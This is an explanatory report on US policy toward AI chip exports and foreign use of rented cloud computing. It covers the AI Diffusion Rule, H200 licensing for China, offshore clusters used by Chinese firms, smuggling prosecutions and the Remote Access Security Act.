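A cloud provider can distinguish training from other work by patterns in network traffic and power use, which it can observe without opening any files. During training, thousands of chips exchange results with each other constantly for weeks. A model that serves the public receives many small requests from outside, and its load rises and falls with the time of day. The provider sees more if it manages the customer's software than if it rents out bare machines. These signals are good enough to identify a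 huge training run by a customer who isn't hiding anything, but they are weaker evidence when a customer disguises the work or divides it between providers that each see only a part.

BIS's proposal would have required each provider to describe the tools it used to detect covered training runs, but it set no standard for how well those tools had to work. This may not have mattered much for the largest runs, since a customer can hardly rent a cluster of 50,000 chips without telling the provider what it is for.

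### California's SB 1047

California came close to adopting customer checks for large clusters in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill mainly about safety duties for developers of the most powerful models. One section applied to operators of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, the same threshold as in Biden's order.

The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, which meant more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The operator had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details and contact information, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. Each time the customer used that much computing power again, the operator had to recheck the information. It had to keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney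 general on request. It also had to be able to promptly shut down everything a customer was using to train or run models.

Much of this list resembles the one in Trump's order, but the purpose was different. SB 1047 was meant to address what a model might do rather than who owned it, so it applied to all customers, American and foreign. The shutdown requirement went further than anything in the federal proposal, which let providers close accounts but did not require them to build a way to stop a training run.

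Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He did not base his veto on the cluster provisions, but the legislature left those provisions out of SB 53, the narrower law on frontier AI that Newsom signed a year later. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but it puts no duties on the companies that rent them chips. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, likewise regulates developers.

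### The Cloud Security Act

On June 30, 2026, Moolenaar, a Republican, and Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced a much more modest federal bill, which went to the Judiciary Committee (U.S. House of Representatives, *Cloud Security Act*, 2026). It would allow cloud companies to tell the Commerce Department when they suspect that customers linked to American adversaries are misusing their services (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, 2026).

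Companies need permission because of the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a privacy law that covers companies offering computer storage or processing to the public. Unless an exception applies, they generally may not disclose what a customer has stored with them or give the government records about the customer. There are exceptions for court orders, the customer's consent, emergencies that threaten life, and the protection of the company's own rights or property. A suspicion that a customer is training models for a Chinese military institute does not clearly fit any of them. The company can close the account, but it risks a lawsuit if it sends the customer's details to Commerce on its own initiative. The bill would add exceptions for such reports.

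The office of Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, called the reports voluntary, but Moolenaar, another sponsor, said the bill "will require" cloud companies to verify the identity of their users. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) also reported that it would impose know-your-customer rules. The official record better supports Gottheimer's description, because the bill's title refers only to "exceptions for notifications" and the parts of the 1986 act that it amends contain exceptions and definitions. If that description is right, a provider could report a suspicious customer but would not have to look for one, and it has a commercial reason not to look.

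The 1986 act might also have conflicted with the mandatory reports that BIS proposed in 2024, which would have included customers' names, payment details and internet addresses. BIS could have argued that it had the authority to require them under IEEPA, which lets the president demand information about the transactions that law regulates. No court ruled on the question, because the reporting requirement never took effect.

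## January 2025 to January 2026: a worldwide licensing scheme gives way to deals

Customer checks would have told the government who was renting large clusters. BIS could also limit foreign training runs more bluntly, by restricting how many chips each country received. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), officially titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, would have done this for most of the world. BIS published the rule on January 15, 2025, in the last week of Biden's presidency, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

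### National limits

The rule required a license to export advanced data center chips to any country, with exceptions based on where the chips were going and where the buyer had its headquarters. The most favored group consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Ten were members of the European Union (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), and the others were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A buyer there could receive any number of chips without a license if its headquarters and ultimate parent were also in the group, so a data center in Germany with a Polish owner did not qualify. The buyer had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to companies outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training the most powerful models.

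For Country Group D:5 countries and Macau, and for their companies anywhere in the world, BIS kept its presumption of denial.

All other countries formed a middle group, which included India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, the Gulf states and 17 members of the European Union. BIS would presume approval of licenses until a country had received chips with a total TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, and would refuse applications after that. With the H100's TPP of 15,832, the limit works out as:

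790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

A government could double its country's limit by giving the United States certain assurances. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described these as covering export controls, clean energy and technology security. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count toward the limit.

Small purchases didn't count either. A buyer in the middle group could receive chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. BIS treated a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, thought someone could still collect many chips by setting up several shell organizations. They proposed an allowance of about 300 H100s, which they considered closer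 to what researchers and small businesses need.

| Limit | TPP | H100s (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country with an agreement | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One company with a national authorization, per country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

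### Where an authorized company could build

The last two rows of the table concern companies that BIS had vetted in advance. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that their chips did not count against the host country's allocation. A national authorization let a company build data centers in one named country, up to a limit that rose every quarter. This authorization was open to companies from anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries.

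A universal authorization was for companies with their headquarters in the favored group, such as Microsoft or Google. They could build anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries without further licenses, as long as they respected three limits on where their computing power was:

- An American company could have no more than 50 percent of it outside the United States.
- Any authorized company could have no more than 25 percent outside the favored group.
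- It could have no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group.

BIS measured these shares in TPP and counted the controlled chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. An American cloud company with 400,000 H100s would have to keep at least 200,000 at home. It could put up to 100,000 in the middle group, with no more than 28,000 in any one of those countries, such as Malaysia. If it put none in the middle group, it could put 200,000 in Norway, because the 7 percent limit did not apply to the 18 partners. The White House fact sheet mentioned only the 7 percent figure and did not explain that the partners were exempt from it. The legal text is clear on this, and BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) gives the same shares.

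Both authorizations set demanding security conditions. Data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for unclassified data in commercial clouds, and have an outside assessor confirm it every year. Their server rooms could have no windows and needed either roving guards around the clock or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. The owner had to vet staff, plan against seizure of the chips, report its inventory twice a year and remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain. An applicant for a national authorization also had to show that it could prove its chips had not left the country, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach secure servers nearby.

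### The control on model weights

A country that can't import enough chips to train a powerful model could still get one by copying the weights. The rule therefore made certain weights a controlled item, and BIS gave them their own code, export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. It initially covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers don't publish the weights) trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order on AI safety.

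BIS did not control open models, and it exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. If it took 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model as good as the best open one, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have been exempt.

Exporters needed a license to send controlled weights to any country, and BIS would presumably refuse one if the recipient was headquartered outside the favored group. Companies from the group could store weights without a license in facilities that met the main security standards, almost anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries.

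BIS also applied the foreign direct product rule to model weights, treating a data center full of controlled chips like a factory and the model trained there like its product. A model trained in Malaysia on H100s, and later versions of it, would thus have fallen under American export law even if the developer, the data center's owner and the training data had no connection with the United States.

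This gave BIS a way to deal with rented computing power under ECRA. The rental remained a service, but a large enough training run now produced a controlled item. BIS warned cloud providers that if they helped a customer from outside the favored group train such a model, the customer might export it illegally, and the provider might be liable for assisting. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes this as a presumption that effectively restricted cloud services for Chinese developers. BIS's wording was a little milder. BIS told providers to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, to apply for a license or inform the customer of the duty to do so.

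A stricter condition barred companies with an authorization from training a controlled model for a customer from outside the favored group of countries, or training their own outside those countries, without permission. They could fine-tune an existing model using no more than 25 percent of the original training operations, and they could let foreign customers run finished models. None of these provisions would have affected a Chinese company that rented a cluster for a run of 5 × 10^25 operations.

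### Why officials wanted the largest clusters at home or in allied countries

The White House wrote that it was essential not to "offshore this critical technology". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. In the rule's preamble, BIS cited intelligence assessments that advanced models could help people without specialist training develop weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

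A government has more control over a system that is physically on its territory. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, people in Washington worried that a foreign country hosting a cluster could divert the chips to China, fail to protect the model weights from spies, or seize an American company's data center. These concerns explain why the rule limited even trusted American companies, which no one suspected of smuggling. The rule also rested on the assumption that breakthroughs in the coming decade would need ever more computing power. If smaller clusters can produce equally dangerous models, the location of the largest clusters matters less.

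The limits also gave the United States something to bargain with. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the rule as turning chip sales into a diplomatic tool, because a government that wanted more chips would have to offer something in return. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, the rule was a compromise between controlling the technology, promoting American exports and gaining leverage.

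### Objections

Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass" that the administration had drafted in secret. It argued that the restrictions would do nothing for security, partly because they covered technology found in ordinary gaming computers. The point about gaming computers is weak, because the rule preserved a license exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centers, so companies could still export gaming cards to most of the world. Nvidia also argued more broadly that the United States leads by competing and sharing its technology, and that the rule would push customers away.

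Microsoft had a narrower objection. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (February 2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported the security standards and the restrictions on use but wanted BIS to drop the numerical limits. He wrote that customers in countries such as Poland and India had begun to worry about whether they could buy enough computing power in future, and that they might turn to Chinese suppliers, as many countries had done for 5G telecommunications. Microsoft still planned to spend more than half of that year's $80 billion AI infrastructure budget in the United States.

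Governments in the middle group resented their status. On the day of the announcement, the European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), its members objected that the rule split the EU's single market by putting member states in different tiers. India and Israel also complained.

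The rule's defenders thought American companies could withstand some limits. Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, told a symposium in April 2025 that the United States and its allies had an extraordinary advantage in computing power and should be careful where they sent it. Combs (2025), in *Nvidia has done just fine*, reports that Buchanan pointed to Nvidia's share price and the very high demand for its chips. This is a good answer to the charge that the controls were ruining Nvidia, because a company that sells every chip it can make loses little when one buyer drops out. But Buchanan's argument does not address Smith's point that a customer planning a data center for 2028 wants to know whether the chips will be available.

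Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, was asked whether the controls would speed up China's efforts to do without American technology. He answered that China was already doing what it wanted to do (The National, *US commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms*, 2025).

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted to keep the tiers but change some details. They would have added the whole EU, Israel and Switzerland to the favored group, raised India's limit, and dropped the 7 percent limit, since the 25 percent limit and the security conditions already addressed the same risk. Their main argument for a worldwide scheme was that controls on some countries push smuggling into others. After BIS put controls on the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, partly over fears of diversion to China, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. If BIS required licenses there too, they expected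 smuggling to move again, perhaps to India or Latin America.

### The decision of May 2025

On May 13, 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, told its enforcement officers not to enforce the AI diffusion rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected mainly that the rule would have burdened American companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by making them second-tier partners. BIS promised to replace the rule and to rescind it formally, which it did only in November 2026.

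BIS issued three guidance documents the same day. One warned companies about using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, and another listed signs that a buyer might be diverting American chips. The third, the *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), dealt with training AI models for Chinese customers. BIS presented it as an update to its earlier advisory opinions.

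The statement described three situations that might require a license. In the first, an exporter sells chips to a cloud provider knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. In the second, a provider that already has chips uses them for such training, which BIS wrote could be an in-country transfer. In the third, an American supports such training in any way, for instance by working under a contract.

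All three applied only if the company knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A Malaysian data center could still train a shopping assistant for a company in Hangzhou. The statement mostly explained how existing rules on weapons and military intelligence applied to AI, but it also introduced the argument that a cloud provider's choice of customer could count as a transfer of the chips. BIS used that argument much more widely in November 2026.

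According to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025), BIS's guidance gave exporters "knowledge" that could trigger a license requirement, because a company warned about a risk could not easily claim to be unaware of it. BIS added that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support the uses it had warned about, even if the companies had broken no rule. The National Law Review concluded that dropping the Diffusion Rule had reopened the cloud loophole for ordinary commercial training.

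### Agreements with the Gulf states

Kessler had promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing AI with trusted countries. The strategy produced its first large results in the Gulf, where exports of advanced chips had required a license since 2023. Biden's officials had spent months helping to arrange a deal between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, but never reached a wider agreement with the United Arab Emirates.

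Trump visited the Gulf in the same week as the decision on the Diffusion Rule. He and the Emirati president presented plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and American companies would help operate. The Emirates promised to align their rules on protecting technology with those of the United States, and to invest in American data centers at least as large as those in the Emirates.

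The Commerce Department did not approve chip exports to G42 and to Humain, a state-backed company in Saudi Arabia, until November 2025. Each company could receive up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to strict security and reporting requirements, though the department published few details. A GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, so each approval allowed a total of up to roughly 2.1 billion. That is more than twice the Diffusion Rule's ordinary limit for a whole country. It is also close to what the rule would have let a single company with a national authorization install by the spring of 2026, if the company had met the published security conditions and its government had reached an agreement with Washington. The new deals thus departed from the rule more in method than in quantity, because the government negotiated terms with each buyer instead of setting them in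 advance for everyone.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had warned against relying on this method a few days before Trump's trip. They argued that the State and Commerce Departments had few staff, and that dozens of separate negotiations would either stall exports or lead the United States to give up valuable technology for illusory concessions. But they favored a hard bargain with the Gulf states, which would get chips only if they stopped investing in China's AI and semiconductor industries.

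### Promoting American AI abroad

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an order to promote AI exports. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* put the Secretary of State in charge of a government-wide strategy and required the Commerce Department to set up a program within 90 days, through which groups of companies would propose complete packages for particular countries. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, each package had to include hardware with cloud services and networking, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming.

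Companies also had to name the target countries in their proposals, explain who would run the system and say what federal help they wanted. PolicyRisk's *U.S. Boosts AI Chip and Software Exports to Friendly Nations Worldwide* lists loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance among the possible forms of help. The program did not exempt anyone from export controls, so a company that won federal backing for a data center in a country where chip exports required a license still had to apply to BIS for one.

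### Selected chips for China

Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed several times in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 there, the weaker chip Nvidia had designed to stay just below the 2023 limits. In July the government promised to grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October.

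On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the United States. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, and so the same TPP, which is nearly seven times that of the H20. It also has more and faster memory than the H100.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. AMD's MI325X, which BIS named alongside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the rule's limit of 21,000. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data center chips are well above that limit.

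The change applied only to chips that buyers in China or Macau received directly from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries and for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting a license for H200s shipped to Shanghai than to Singapore.

To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter had to show that the sale would not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity needed to make similar or better chips for the United States. A product's exports to China and Macau could not exceed, in total TPP, half of what the manufacturer had shipped to customers in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could seek licenses to export up to 500,000 to China. That would be ten times the number of H100s that the Diffusion Rule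 had allowed Poland over three years without a special agreement.

An independent American laboratory also had to test each shipment in the United States. It could test a sample of its own choosing, and it had to confirm the chips' processing power, memory and speed of connection to other chips. The laboratory could have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. Such tests can detect chips that are faster than the manufacturer declared, but not how the buyer will use them. The requirement also meant that chips made in Taiwan had to enter the United States before going to China. On January 14 Trump had imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the country for reexport, which gave the government its share of the sales.

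The exporter also had to confirm that the chips were not for military or intelligence purposes, weapons programs or companies on the Entity List, and that no such user would have remote access to them. The recipient had to describe its know-your-customer procedures for excluding these users, and the exporter had to pass the description on to BIS.

The exporter also had to list intended remote users that were located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or had their headquarters or ultimate parent there. The list might be empty for a Chinese company that used the chips itself, but for a large Chinese cloud provider it would cover most of the customers it expected to serve on those chips, and would soon be out of date. A recipient that rented out the chips also had to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them to anyone the application had not named,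 unless BIS agreed. This revived part of the control on model weights. It covered training runs of any size, but only on chips that BIS had licensed under the new policy.

BIS reserved the right to check the exporter's certifications by any method it chose. But much of the information comes from the Chinese recipient, and an American exporter has few ways to verify it. BIS expected about 100 additional license applications a year, few enough that officials could at least examine each one closely.

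The number of chips that have reached China under this policy is hard to establish, because ECRA requires the government to keep license applications confidential and most public information comes from the companies. In late February 2026 Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers, but that the company had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would allow the imports.

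### The arguments over selling to China

Supporters of the sales argue that the world should keep building on American technology. Nvidia and Microsoft had made this argument about the middle group, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, extended it to China. Developers who work with Nvidia's chips write their programs for its software, which makes it hard to switch to Huawei. Supporters say that if Nvidia cannot sell in China, Huawei will get the revenue, improve its chips and eventually export them. BIS gave a more cautious justification in January, saying that the conditions would keep China's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States and protect the supply of chips for American customers.

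Opponents consider computing power itself the advantage worth protecting. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, told the government in 2025 that the country's lead in AI depended on keeping its lead in computing power. It asked for tighter limits on China's access to chips and a crackdown on smuggling, and it supported the Diffusion Rule. On this view, a Chinese laboratory with more H200s can train stronger models and serve more users right away, while any benefit to the United States from the laboratory's dependence on Nvidia would come later, if at all.

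Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Nvidia wants to sell chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that would buy them. Huang's argument depends on whether Chinese companies would keep buying American chips if they had a choice. Beijing was steering buyers toward domestic chips even while Nvidia's H20 was on offer, so sales may slow Huawei less than Huang suggests. But an American refusal to sell would also have held China back less than Anthropic's argument implies, for as long as Beijing was turning the chips away.

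## 2023 to 2026: how Chinese companies use American chips outside China

While the US and Chinese governments argued over which chips Nvidia could ship to China, Chinese companies were already using better ones in other countries. News reports and speeches in Congress often treat three practices as one. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a foreign data center, have a subsidiary or partner own chips abroad, or buy chips smuggled into China. Before November 2026, renting was generally lawful, most subsidiaries had needed a license to buy chips since late 2023, and smuggling was a crime.

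### Who contracts with whom

A rental involves at least two contracts. For example, a Malaysian data center company buys servers from a manufacturer, then sells time on them to a developer in Shanghai, sometimes through a reseller. American export law applied to the sale of the servers, but a Malaysian buyer did not need a license until November 2026. The developer was buying a service, which BIS's advisory opinions had placed outside the EAR.

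The law firm Baker McKenzie points to exceptions, such as the weapons and military-intelligence uses in BIS's 2025 guidance. Freshfields notes that the licensing rules for Americans could also limit, in practice, what a data center offered or how much Americans took part in the business. These problems did not arise with an ordinary commercial customer in Shanghai.

When a Chinese group wants to own the chips, its subsidiary in Singapore or Tokyo signs the purchase contract. The headquarters test covers that purchase, but it applies only to shipments and transfers. A subsidiary could therefore keep chips it had already installed, and its parent company in China could go on using them over the network.

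The headquarters test does not depend on who will use the chips or whose money pays for them, so a partner company with Malaysian owners could buy a cluster for a single Chinese customer that had agreed in advance to rent all of it for years. This arrangement is economically close to ownership, but under the rules before November 2026 it was a rental.

In a smuggling case, the buyer usually tells the manufacturer that the servers will stay in a country where they are allowed, but the servers are then sent to China without a license. This has been illegal for the most advanced chips since October 2022, regardless of who owns the companies involved. If an inspector finds every server in its rack in Malaysia, those servers have not been smuggled, but the inspection does not show who is using them.

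### Clusters in Jakarta, Osaka and Malaysia

In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal traced one rental from the chipmaker to the customer. Nvidia sold Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres sold 32 racks of servers for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, which installed them in Jakarta. Each rack holds 72 chips, so the cluster has about 2,300. INF Tech, a Shanghai company, rented the cluster to train models for finance and for medical research such as drug discovery. The Journal found no apparent breach of American export rules at any step, and INF Tech denied doing military research.

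A much larger case came to light in Japan a month later. The Financial Times reported that Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging service WeChat, had gained access to most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka. They belonged to Datasection, a Japanese company that had previously worked mainly in marketing data. The contract was worth more than $1.2 billion over three years and ran through an intermediary. A Blackwell chip of the type reported has a TPP of about 36,000, so the whole cluster corresponds to:

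15,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 34,000 H100s

Tencent could not have imported any of these chips into China without a license that BIS would presumably have refused.

Renting chips abroad is less convenient than owning a cluster at home, partly because training data can be very hard to move. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held 4.8 petabytes (4.8 million gigabytes) of data for training an AI model, which would have taken months to send over the internet. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, or around 2,400 chips if each server had the usual eight.

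These reports rest on leaked documents, unnamed sources and company statements, and they cover only the deals that journalists found. But they do show that customers could in practice rent chips that BIS would not have let them buy.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the clearest example of how the three practices can be hard to separate. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that it had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Renting chips located in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers was legal, but American officials wanted to know whether Megaspeed was really a Chinese company and whether all the chips had stayed where they were supposed to be.

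The US investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments reported in CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In June 2025, officials checked Megaspeed in person in Singapore with local police. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The server manufacturer Super Micro has since announced that it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025.

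The case became a political scandal in November 2026, after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The Justice Department confirmed that it was leading a criminal investigation. On November 23 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, and a day later Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government would continue its own investigation (The News International, *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*, 2026). Megaspeed replied that it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has systems for complying with American export controls. It also announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

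On December 8, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan made the most direct allegation so far. *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that their indictment accuses Shuwei Shao of financing the purchase of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinating the servers' shipment to China. Shao heads a Chinese electronics company that prosecutors describe as affiliated with both Megaspeed and the Chinese military. As evidence, they cite messages between Shao and a co-defendant and photographs of the two men together.

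Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed itself. No court has yet tested the allegations against Shao, whom prosecutors describe as a fugitive. Jensen Huang had told Congress the week before that he had seen no evidence of such a diversion. Nvidia said it was cooperating with the government. It has also delayed its quarterly report to the securities regulator while it examines possible export control violations.

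The affair also increased the pressure on BIS to act on lawful renting, although the criminal allegations concern shipments of servers to China. In November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the coming rule could help the department answer its critics. If the allegations are true, a rule on renting would not have stopped the shipments, which already needed a license.

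### The American prosecutions

The indictment of Shao grew out of the largest American case about diverted AI chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, the company's former sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and a former contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. They now accuse Shao, Liaw and Chang of scheming to divert more than $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers with Nvidia chips to China, and have charged them with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Shao and Chang are fugitives, Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Sun pleaded guilty in October. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance process.

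Earlier cases were much smaller. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals who ran a local company with sending H100s and other Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. That November, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with exporting about 400 A100s and trying to export H100s and H200s. In Texas, a businessman and his company pleaded guilty to exporting or attempting to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025.

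The Justice Department announced the Texas pleas on December 8, 2025, the same day Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The timing was awkward for officials who had just described such chips as a danger to national security. Trump's announcement does not affect the legal case, because the crime is shipping the chips without a license, and an H200 still needs one.

Singapore does not enforce unilateral American export controls, so its prosecutors have instead brought fraud charges over false statements that buyers allegedly made to server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. The servers may have contained Nvidia chips under American controls. Prosecutors first charged three men in February 2025. By July 2026 they had added fraud and money-laundering charges against four people and new charges against four companies (Hsiao, 2026, *Singapore files additional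 fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*).

All these cases are about hardware and what people said to obtain it. No defendant is accused of a crime merely for renting out computing power.

### Estimates of diversion and overseas use

The best-known estimate of smuggling comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In June 2025 it estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Its researchers worked from scattered public evidence, including press reports of individual deals, and the range is wide because they had to make assumptions about how much smuggling went unreported.

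The Financial Times used a different method a month later. From sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade, it concluded that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had been sold in China in the three months after the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025. If an eight-chip server cost about $500,000, the sum would buy:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 500,000 × 8 = 16,000 chips

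At that pace, about 64,000 chips would enter China in a year, less than half the think tank's median. The two figures can both be right, because the newspaper counted only what it could document and covered a different year.

The alleged Super Micro scheme is a third point of comparison. Its $2.5 billion would pay for 40,000 to 67,000 chips at $300,000 to $500,000 per server. That total is an allegation, and it does not show how many servers reached China. But if even a quarter of them arrived in 2024, this scheme alone would have reached the bottom of the think tank's range for that year. The low end therefore looks implausible if prosecutors can prove most of their case. Huang acknowledged to senators on December 3, 2026, that computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China, but he gave no number.

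Nvidia's revenue from Singapore is a poor measure of diversion, though some commentators have used it to infer much larger diversion. Singapore made up about 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, but that figure is based on where Nvidia sends its invoices, and many multinational companies handle purchasing through Singapore. Nvidia reported that less than 2 percent of its revenue came from products it shipped there.

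Overseas use is even harder to measure, since renting was lawful and no general American rule required anyone to report it. The reporting duty BIS proposed in 2024 never took effect, and it would not have covered foreign-owned data centers. The published deals give a minimum. The clusters in Jakarta and Osaka are together equivalent to about 40,000 H100s, although Tencent had most, not all, of the Osaka cluster. That is not far below the 50,000 that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an ordinary middle-group country over three years. The true total must be larger, because these are only two deals, but the public evidence does not support a precise figure.

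The totals for renting and smuggling cannot simply be added together, because a chip in a Malaysian data center may serve Chinese customers one month and others the next, while a smuggled chip is presumably available to its Chinese owner all year. Smuggled chips also come without the manufacturer's support. Nvidia has argued that this makes building data centers with them a losing proposition, but the prices buyers were willing to pay suggest that many of them disagreed.

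### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress's main response has been a bill about renting chips, the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed a first version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0. The full House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026.

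The bill would add remote access to the acts that ECRA covers, next to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Under the text in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), remote access has four elements:

- A foreign person gains access to an item under American export jurisdiction.
- The access is through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
- The person is somewhere other than where the item is.
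- The Secretary of Commerce has determined that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

INF Tech's use of the Jakarta cluster from Shanghai would meet the first three conditions, because the company is a foreign person, it connects over a network from another country, and the Blackwell chips are subject to American law wherever they are. If the Secretary made the necessary determination, BIS could write a regulation requiring a license. It could then punish violations by the customer or the provider, and bar violators from using or providing remote access to controlled items.

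The engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur are a less certain case. Under the definition, they would be "remote" if they connected from a hotel, but not if they worked inside the data center that housed the machines. BIS could probably deal with a gap like this through its rules on end use.

The definition also covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Negligence is a lower standard than the knowledge that the EAR's end-use rules require, so a provider that failed to make reasonable checks could be liable even if it did not know who its customer was. BIS told the industry in 2009 that providers had no duty to ask about their customers, and the bill could in effect create one. The bill does not specify whether the customer's or the provider's negligence counts. It keeps the existing standard of proof for criminal cases.

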